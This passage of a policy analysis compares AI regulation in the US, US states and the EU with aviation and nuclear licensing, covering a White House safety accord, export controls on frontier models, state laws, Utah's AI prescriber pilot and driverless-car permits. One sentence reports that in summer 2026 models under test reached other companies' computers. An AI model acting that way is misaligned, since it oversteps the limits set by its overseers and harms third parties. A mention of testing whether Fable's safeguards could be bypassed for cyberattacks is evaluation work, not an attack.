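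Secrecy may weaken the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry worried companies outside the meetings would not volunteer because they knew too little about it. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had pointed out that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework.

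On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The Accord covers internal controls, monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. It is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a description of it as "morally binding".

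The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

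The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments makes a release depend on their findings. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 30 December, release a new model in January and receive the audit report in the summer without missing a deadline.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together work like a licence, even though no single step creates one. Officials decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. OpenAI accepted the request about GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced a competitor's products off the market, so its consent was hardly free. The think tank objects to one president holding this power in secret, because he could favour a company his family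 had invested in or give one political party early access to a new model before an election. It does not claim that the action against Mythos was necessarily wrong, and it thinks another administration might have done the same.

The administration says that companies make their own decisions and the government offers tests and advice, but its officials have not kept to this account. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was asked in Congress whether the next company would come forward voluntarily. He answered that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers stay outside the process in the June order, and that the industry now knows this (S&P Global, 2026).

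Anthropic legally needed a licence for 18 days, but only to give foreign nationals access, while OpenAI never needed one. The table compares both cases with what a licensing law would normally contain.

| Element of a licensing law | Export controls on Fable and Mythos | GPT-5.6 review and August framework |
|---|---|---|
| A rule against release without permission | Only for access by foreign nationals | None |
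| Published criteria | None for these models | None |
| A decision by a set date | None; the controls lasted until the department withdrew them | Up to 30 days of access under the framework, but no formal decision |
| A permission with a named holder | An exemption for trusted partners, then withdrawal of the controls | None |
| A way to challenge a refusal | A lawsuit against the order | No formal refusal to challenge |

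The most important thing missing is a general rule. The June letter applied to one company, and Kessler confirmed that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not have to be reviewed by other departments. A developer planning a release in January 2027 can find out whether its model needs clearance only by asking, because the threshold may be classified.

"De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on the few companies at the frontier, at least in the summer of 2026, but it is a less accurate description of the law. A developer that ignored a request to delay a launch would not break any rule by releasing its model, although it might receive a letter like the one Anthropic received within days. That uncertainty gives companies a reason to prefer a statute. Anthropic complied with the June order but repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through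 a transparent process set out in law.

### State laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to frontier developers in general and do not depend on private letters. All three are aimed mainly at companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above a computing threshold.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
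|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, more for repeat violations | $3 million per violation |
| Approval before release | No | No | No |

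SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and to follow that framework. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessment. For models it uses only internally, it must send summaries of its risk assessments to the state. It is uncertain how the EU's rules apply to such models. SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

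The California law lets companies design their own precautions and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents this as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point. The argument is reasonable for risks that build up slowly, but weaker for a model that could do great damage in its first week, because the evidence would arrive after the release.

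Illinois will be the first state to require annual audits by an independent third party, and developers will pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law, according to Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI*. The state attorney general enforces the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The auditor examines the company's safety practices only once a year, so a developer that releases a new model every few months will usually release several between audits.

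New York came closer to controlling releases. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and made the law more like California's. Even under the original ban, the developer would have first judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state could have sued afterwards.

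The state laws and the federal framework can also cover different models. Hecht and colleagues note that the states use computing power as the criterion, while the June order uses a classified test of cyber skills. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations might require no report in California and still be a covered frontier model under the federal framework. Kaplan's December post for Anthropic put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below that figure, so the two sets of rules may often cover different models.

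### Utah's AI prescriber

US law sometimes requires permission before AI is used. Utah, for example, normally allows only licensed clinicians to prescribe medicines. Under a 2024 law, the state's AI office can agree to relax state rules for a company that wants to try out an AI service, and can set conditions.

On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review described the supervision in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). It loosens in stages:

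1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Patient 60 therefore has the same protection as someone whose doctor uses software to draft a prescription. Patient 300 may already be using the cream when a physician notices a mistake. A physician may never look at the decision for patient 900.

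These numbers limit what the state can learn. If the physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes cause irritation and patients can stop the treatment. It would be alarming for a blood thinner, and the state would need many more reviewed cases before it could loosen supervision.

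Utah had earlier allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. A renewal is a smaller step, because a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. With Nolla, the state has let an AI choose the initial treatment, but only from a narrow range.

Legally, the pilot resembles an operating approval. Utah has permitted a named company to provide a particular service under stated conditions, and a company that copied Nolla's software would need its own permission to start prescribing.

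### Driverless cars in California

California has an older system, in which the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit for autonomous vehicles. The first allows a company to test on public roads with a safety driver, the second to test without one, and the third to deploy its vehicles for public use.

To get a deployment permit, a company must define the conditions in which its vehicles can drive themselves, including road types, speeds and weather. It must give the DMV evidence from its tests and certify that the vehicles will not drive themselves outside those conditions. It also needs insurance or other financial cover of $5 million, a data recorder in each vehicle and a plan for dealing with the police and fire services. To add faster roads or drive in worse weather, it must apply to the DMV again.

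A company that wants to carry paying passengers needs a further permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services. The commission looks at passenger safety, such as what happens when someone feels ill in a car with no driver. It requires the company to hold the DMV's permit first and largely leaves it to the DMV to judge how well the vehicle drives.

Federal law covers the car. As with any other car, the manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards for things such as brakes, lights and crash protection. A vehicle that cannot meet a standard, perhaps because it has no steering wheel, needs a federal exemption. The standards were written for cars with human drivers and do not test whether software can recognise a cyclist or give way to an ambulance. States have traditionally licensed drivers, so California now also judges the software.

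The suspension of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, shows how much depends on the state permits. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The cars still had their federal certification, but Cruise could no longer run them in California without a driver.

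### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI covered important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, without requiring anyone to get permission. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess the impact of their systems.

The law never took effect in that form. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in June. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027.

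The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments, and relies mainly on disclosure and human review. Developers must give deployers documentation about their systems. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans must tell applicants so, explain a refusal, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review. The developer can sell the system and the bank can use it without the state's approval.

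Utah and California required permission for AI to do work that people already needed a licence to do, namely prescribing medicines, driving and carrying passengers for money. Colorado did not require a licence for software that rejects job applications, which people can do without a personal licence. If other states follow this pattern, existing occupational licences will be a better guide to where AI needs permission than the power of the underlying model.

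### Whether permission for a use relies on a finding about the model

None of these decisions seems to rely on an official finding about a general-purpose model. In Utah, the evidence comes from physicians who review the finished service's decisions about real patients. Colorado has developers give documents to deployers, much as the EU does, but no authority has to confirm that the documents are accurate.

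California comes closest to reliance, because its utilities commission accepts the DMV's judgement about a vehicle instead of repeating it. The DMV accepts the manufacturer's certification that the car meets federal standards, although this is a company's statement rather than an agency's finding. Both the judgement and the certification cover a complete vehicle or driving system with a known purpose. The commission would learn nothing useful from a separate certificate for one neural network inside the car.

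Federal tests of frontier models would not currently help these authorities much. CAISI examined whether people could bypass Fable's safeguards to use it for cyberattacks, but a state medical official would want to know whether an AI can tell when a rash is not acne. The state frontier laws produce more public information, but they focus on catastrophes.

The lack of a connection also matters when a model changes. Suppose a prescribing service ran on another company's general-purpose model, and that company replaced the model after the 500th patient. The physicians' reviews would cover only the old version. The frontier laws might require the developer to publish a report on the new model, but they would not require it to tell the officials who approved the service. Unless the state's agreement required the service to report the change and restart the count, the weekly sample would be the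 only check on the new version from the start.

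## How far the law already matches design certification and operating approval

The argument that AI law already works in two stages, as aviation and nuclear law do, rests on four premises:

1. The law treats the model and the system as separate objects.
2. Each object has its own duties and its own supervisor.
3. The model stage feeds into the system stage.
4. Both stages come before anyone uses the product.

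The argument is strongest for the EU's AI Act, which regulates both models and systems in one statute. The first two premises are largely true of the Act. The third is true of documents but not of official findings. The fourth is true only if a company's own assessment counts as a stage.

### Separate objects and separate supervisors

The AI Act explicitly covers both models and systems, though it never defines an AI model on its own. A hospital triage program and the general-purpose model inside it fall under different chapters, and different companies are usually responsible for them. US law is patchier. Bills in Congress would regulate frontier models, and a few states require permits for particular uses, but no statute connects the two.

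The second premise is also roughly true in the EU, where the AI Office supervises models and national authorities supervise most systems. But having separate supervisors is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because US aviation and nuclear law each use one supervisor. That supervisor makes separate decisions on design and operation, each with its own holder and conditions.

The AI Act has no such decision at model level, so a developer that complies fully receives no certificate that the Commission could suspend.

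At system level, a notified body certifies some products, but it issues the certificate to the provider. A hospital that buys the program does not need its own approval. The hospital must put competent people in charge of oversight, which is the Act's nearest equivalent to testing an operator's competence, but no authority checks this in advance.

### What passes from the model to the system

In the EU, the model stage contributes to the system stage mainly through the developer's documents. The NRC's findings on a certified reactor design settle those issues for a plant that uses the design, but no official finding about an AI model does the same for a high-risk system, so EU law fails the test of reliance.

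The AI Act matches aviation law more closely on conditions of use, but only at the later step, where the triage company's instructions for use legally bind the hospital, much as an approved flight manual binds an airline's crew. Between the model's developer and the triage company, conditions depend on contract. If the developer's acceptable-use policy forbids medical uses and the company ignores it, the company may lose access to the model, but no rule in the Act makes the policy itself binding.

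### Whether "before use" means approval

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) defines licensing as a regime in which a product or activity is unlawful until the company behind it proves otherwise. The paper describes the draft AI Act as a first attempt at such a regime because the draft required a conformity assessment before a high-risk system went on sale.

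Their comparison shows how far the draft Act was from licensing. They proposed that a public authority evaluate a written justification for the system before authorising it, and that the public be able to read at least a summary. The draft required only a conformity assessment, which under the final Act providers carry out themselves in seven of the eight listed areas.

The weak version of the fourth premise is that companies must do certain work before release. This will be true of high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply, and it is mostly true of models now, although a developer following the code of practice can send its full report after release. The strong version, which the comparison with aviation depends on, is that someone other than the company must first give approval. This is true only of systems that need a notified body and of a few police uses.

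Aviation and nuclear law also require permission before testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about companies' internal use of their own models, gives two examples. A manufacturer needs a special airworthiness certificate from the FAA to test-fly a new aircraft, and a company needs the NRC's permission to build and operate a test reactor.

The paper treats these as secondary examples, because an accident with a test aircraft or reactor usually stays more local than, for example, a release of a toxic chemical into the air and water. The gap in AI law looks larger by comparison, because in the accidents of summer 2026, models under test reached other companies' computers, and no law had required permission for the tests.

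### The six tests applied

The table shows the results for the EU and the United States. Its entries for the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft reflect what Hashim and colleagues reported in early December.

| | Separate approval | Prior approval | Reliance | Conditions carried over | Fresh review after a change | Operator's competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model rules | None | No | None | By contract | By the provider | Not covered |
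| EU high-risk rules | For some systems; almost never for the deployer | Only where a notified body must assess | None on the model's compliance | Yes, through the instructions for use | Yes, usually by the provider | Required, but not checked in advance |
| MONITOR Act | Model only | Yes, for the model | No second stage | None reported | New models; updates unclear | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | None; tests and a power to block | Compulsory testing only | No second stage | None reported | New models; updates unclear | None reported |
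| FRONTIER Act, July text | None | No | No second stage | Only in an emergency order | By the developer | Not covered |
| US federal practice on models | No formal approval | In effect, for two companies in summer 2026 | No second stage | Temporary limits on who has access | No general rule | Officials help choose early users |
| US state permits for uses | Use only | Yes, for a few uses | Between two California agencies | None from the model; the permit sets its own | In California, for new driving conditions | Partly |

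No row in the table shows approval at both stages. The MONITOR Act would require approval for the model and leave later use to other laws. Utah and California require approval for certain uses without any official finding about a model.

If Congress passed the MONITOR Act and Utah kept its pilot, an AI prescriber built on a frontier model would need federal approval for the model and Utah's approval for the service. That would be closer to aviation's system of prior approval than anything in the EU's rules for the same product. But the two governments would be assessing different things, and neither would have to accept the other's findings.

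The EU's documents, instructions and rules on modification connect the companies in the chain better than any of the US arrangements do, but in most cases the companies assess themselves.

### The high-risk system as an operation or as an aircraft

Even where the EU's two levels resemble stages, it is unclear which ones. The more common-sense reading pairs the model with design and the high-risk system with operation. A developer trains a model once, as Westinghouse designed the AP1000 once, and each use raises its own questions. This reading explains why the Act classifies models by capability and systems by intended purpose. It also fits the idea behind several US bills that the federal government should regulate development and the states should regulate use.

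The EU's assessment has more in common with certifying a design than with licensing a plant, because it covers a product that many customers can use. Another hospital can buy the triage program without anyone assessing it again, whereas another utility that wants an AP1000 needs its own combined licence, since the NRC has to examine that owner and that site.

For the EU, it is better to compare the model to an engine, the system to the aircraft, and the deployer to the airline. US rules require an engine maker to supply instructions for installing and operating its engine, just as the AI Act requires a model's developer to supply documents for integrating the model. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a certified engine works safely in its airframe, and the triage company must likewise show that its whole program is accurate. Boeing needed an amended type certificate when it put new engines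 on the 737 to make the MAX, and the triage company would probably need a new conformity assessment if it replaced its model.

The engine reading also fits the Act's history, since legislators added the rules for models to a law based on product safety. Gardhouse and colleagues call this approach "artifact-centric". It assumes the law can draw a boundary around a model or system at deployment and that its risks then stay fairly stable. This approach works better for engines and aircraft than for AI agents, which can adapt and take actions nobody planned.

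On this reading, both of the EU's levels are product rules, and the Act does not require operators to hold a licence. Other laws already license many operators, including hospitals, banks and doctors, and their supervisors can ask how they use AI. But a hospital's licence does not usually list the AI systems the hospital may use, whereas an airline's certificate limits it to listed aircraft types. Many employers that use AI to rank job applicants hold no comparable licence. Requiring one from every such employer would be out of proportion to the risk, so the missing operating approval is a serious gap only for the most dangerous uses.

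Treating a model like an aircraft engine has problems of its own. The most obvious is that the FAA approves engines, while nobody in the EU approves models. An engine also does little harm until someone installs and runs it, and a thief would gain little by stealing one. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties, which have no equivalent in engine certification, exist because a very capable model could help someone build a weapon whichever product they used it through. These duties include protecting the model's weights from theft.

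Aircraft engines also keep the same function, while a general-purpose AI model can easily be given a new one. Converting a passenger jet into a freighter takes engineers and drawings, but an employer can become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system by writing a prompt. Under both the Act and aviation law, whoever changes the product takes on the maker's responsibilities, but people covered by the Act may not realise that they have changed anything.

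### Certifying a model with no fixed use

The strongest objection to extending design certification to general-purpose models is that they have no fixed use to certify against. The FAA can set standards for an airliner because it knows the aircraft will carry passengers. Writing standards would be much harder for a model that can both draft contracts and control a laboratory robot.

AI Now Institute (2024) raised this objection to proposals for an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines and medical devices. It argued that this kind of approval applies most directly to the final application, where a regulator can most easily check whether a product is safe and effective. It warned of "potentially intractable challenges" at the level of the underlying model.

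Aviation's software rules support the objection. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites DO-178, the standard for airborne software, as proof that regulators can set verifiable safety thresholds for highly complex systems. It says AI regulation lacks such thresholds. But the paper also explains that the assurances DO-178 requires derive from requirements for the larger system, which come from another standard, ARP 4754. Engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed, then decide how thoroughly to check the software behind it. Flight-control software gets the strictest checks, while seat-back entertainment software gets very little checking. A general-purpose model has no specific larger system from which to derive its requirements, so the example is a better argument for certifying finished AI systems than for certifying models.

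Engineers cannot trace the billions of parameters in a neural network to requirements the way they can trace each line of the conventional code that DO-178 deals with.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) states the objection more precisely. It acknowledges that the FDA mostly assesses safety in narrow contexts, because medical devices, unlike foundation models, are not general-purpose. But in the institute's view, generality alone does not rule out approval. Regulators can approve general drug-dispersion software in advance, despite its many purposes, because they understand how it could cause harm. Every route to harm starts when the product reaches consumers, and the FDA can intervene at that point. The institute found that experts did not yet understand or agree on the routes to harm from foundation models.

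The usual reply to the objection is that some dangers do not depend on how a model is used. If a model can teach a beginner to make a nerve agent, it hardly matters whether its customers are banks or schools. The objection then becomes an empirical question about which harmful pathways evaluators now understand well enough to test.

Evaluators can test for this kind of danger by measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what people could already do. They might give one group of beginners the model and internet access, give another group only internet access, and ask both to complete a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for the dangerous one. If 6 of 60 people succeed without the model and 18 of 60 succeed with it, the success rate rises from 10% to 30%. Evaluators can run this test without knowing anything about the model's future customers.

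The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to address risks at the model level if they arise in every context, and through sector rules if they depend on context. The EU's code of practice takes a similar approach by requiring developers of the most capable models to always consider four specified risks.

The reply holds only for a limited kind of certificate. An authority could certify that a model, tested with certain safeguards and tools, did not pose an unacceptable danger, though it would still have to decide whether a rise from 10% to 30% was unacceptable. It could not certify that the model was fit for triage, recruitment or any other particular job.

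Models and the systems built on them raise different risks, so such a certificate would save a medical regulator almost no work. An AI regime with approval at both stages would be safer in some respects than one without, but it would lack the main practical benefit of certifying a reactor design. General findings about a model, such as how often it invents facts, would help the regulator more than the certificate, though the regulator would still have to test the finished program.

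### What earlier proposals would approve

The Ada Lovelace Institute comes closest to proposing separate approval of the model and its use. It interviewed 20 experts, reviewed the literature, and compared foundation models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It recommends one approval gate before a foundation model reaches the market and a second for applications in critical or high-risk areas. Existing agencies in each sector would approve the uses, with requirements that depend on the risk.

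At the second gate, companies could present evidence similar to a clinical study. The institute suggests an observational study of a program that allocates doctors' time according to the symptoms patients describe, which is close to the triage example. An agency would then have evidence about the finished program in its setting instead of relying only on the earlier approval of the model.

The institute wants the first gate, at the model level, because if regulators waited for applications, thousands of products might already contain the same fault. A racial stereotype in a model's output, for example, may come from the training data, from how the developer cleaned that data, or from users' prompts. Some of these problems, however, show up only in an application.

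It proposes lighter approval requirements and more disclosure at first, so that officials can learn from each review, and standard thresholds once experts have agreed on tests. It does not claim that regulators already know what a model should have to achieve. This gradual approach is a reasonable answer to the lack of standards, although a regulator that is still learning will sometimes approve a dangerous model or delay a safe one.

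Approval would also need far more staff than the EU has assigned to this work. The institute points out that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and that the UK's nuclear regulator had about £90 million and 700 staff. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people.

Malgieri and Pasquale would tie approval more closely to use, and in some cases the licence would depend on who wanted the technology and why. For example, some software can detect possible signs of Parkinson's disease in the way people move a computer mouse. Under their proposal, a health-care provider could get a licence to use it for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to discriminate against people with the disease could not. Such a licence would be closer to an operating approval than anything in the AI Act's general rules for high-risk systems is.

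Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that acting only after release can leave a regulator with no good option. When Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, many users who depended on them were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the restrictions were justified, but that a check before release would have avoided the dilemma. To keep licensing manageable, they would start with the largest companies, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people. They admit that size is a poor guide to danger, since a start-up could sell a harmful program for grading students.

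Several later proposals also divide approval into stages, but these are stages in the life of a single model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses requiring government approval to train a model, release its weights and offer it through an API. It draws on the FAA's approval of aircraft designs and factories, and on the NRC's construction permits and operating licences. It omits the FAA's approval of airlines, and its nuclear example is the older route, in which the NRC licenses each plant individually. The scheme would tightly control developers but let a hospital or employer use an approved model as it liked.

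Their analysis of the legal obstacles is more useful here. They conclude that US courts would probably allow an approval requirement for releasing models, even if the First Amendment protects some of the software. They think it probably protects algorithms but not weights. The harder problems are that Congress would have to pass a new law and that agencies might write rules too slowly to keep up with the technology. They also advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Anthropic had no such entitlement when the government restricted Fable in June 2026.

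*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting oversight even earlier. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. As models became more dangerous, companies might also have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for their plants. Eventually they might need approval for particular runs. These requirements would all apply before the model was finished, so they would add a stage before design certification without addressing the model's operation.

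Changes made by others are a further difficulty. Aviation law requires a firm that modifies someone else's aircraft to get its own approval, and the number of such firms is manageable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that those who modify AI models range from individuals to large corporations worldwide. Some lack the information to judge what they have changed, and the original developer cannot predict every modification.

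Williams and colleagues expect the law will have to make original developers reduce these risks, for example by limiting the modifications they allow. They would add duties for companies that modify a model only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems more realistic than requiring a supplemental certificate for every fine-tuned model, but it cannot do much about models whose weights are already public.

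### How common the split is elsewhere

Few other places have copied the EU's division. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI in places without their own frontier developer. They included the EU as one jurisdiction, along with France, Germany, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and others. They did not cover the United States or China.

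Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for each jurisdiction and checked every instrument against a written test of relevance. They looked for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and incident reporting. They recorded a confirmed absence when a complete search found nothing. Outside experts then reviewed the results. The researchers used an AI model to help extract most of the provisions, and a person checked each one against the original text.

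A review of 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills found 382 relevant provisions, only 22% of them in binding law. Of 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a similar concept, half described a model and only four described a system in the AI Act's sense. Only the EU separated models from systems in binding law. Elsewhere, it was often unclear whether a rule applied to training a model, using a system built on it, or both.

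For provisions on risk assessment, the study also recorded when the duty applied. It labelled duties before release "upstream" and later ones "downstream".

| When the duty applies | Number of provisions |
|---|---|
| Upstream only | 6 |
| Downstream only | 5 |
| Both upstream and downstream | 13 |
| Across the whole lifecycle | 31 |

Nineteen provisions had an upstream label and 18 had a downstream one. Thirteen had both, which shows that lawmakers usually write one duty to cover several stages. The labels record when a duty applies, not whether it concerns a model or a system, so these counts cannot directly show how many jurisdictions regulate models and systems separately. Only 14 of the 19 upstream provisions fell on a provider, and several of the 19 were in bills that had not passed.

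The results for evaluation are similar. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing or checking AI, of which 90 allowed or required self-assessment and 30 allowed or required an independent third party. Most applied to a system in its context rather than to a model because of its capabilities. Only six were in binding law, and two of those imposed a duty to evaluate on the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, which is hard to reconcile with its finding about South Korea.

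South Korea is the closest parallel to the EU. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a system must also meet tests of how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. But according to the study, South Korea's definitions cover systems, so the country regulates by computing power without making the model a separate legal object.

The study probably makes EU law look somewhat more complete than it is, because the researchers based part of their framework on the AI Act. They acknowledge this and warn against generalising from their sample, which they did not choose at random. Neither problem is likely to explain why the division is so rare, since they also counted definitions and provisions that looked nothing like the EU's.

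Institutions for approving models are even rarer. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models that companies choose to submit. Only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. The other ten bodies could warn a government about a dangerous model but could not keep it off the market.
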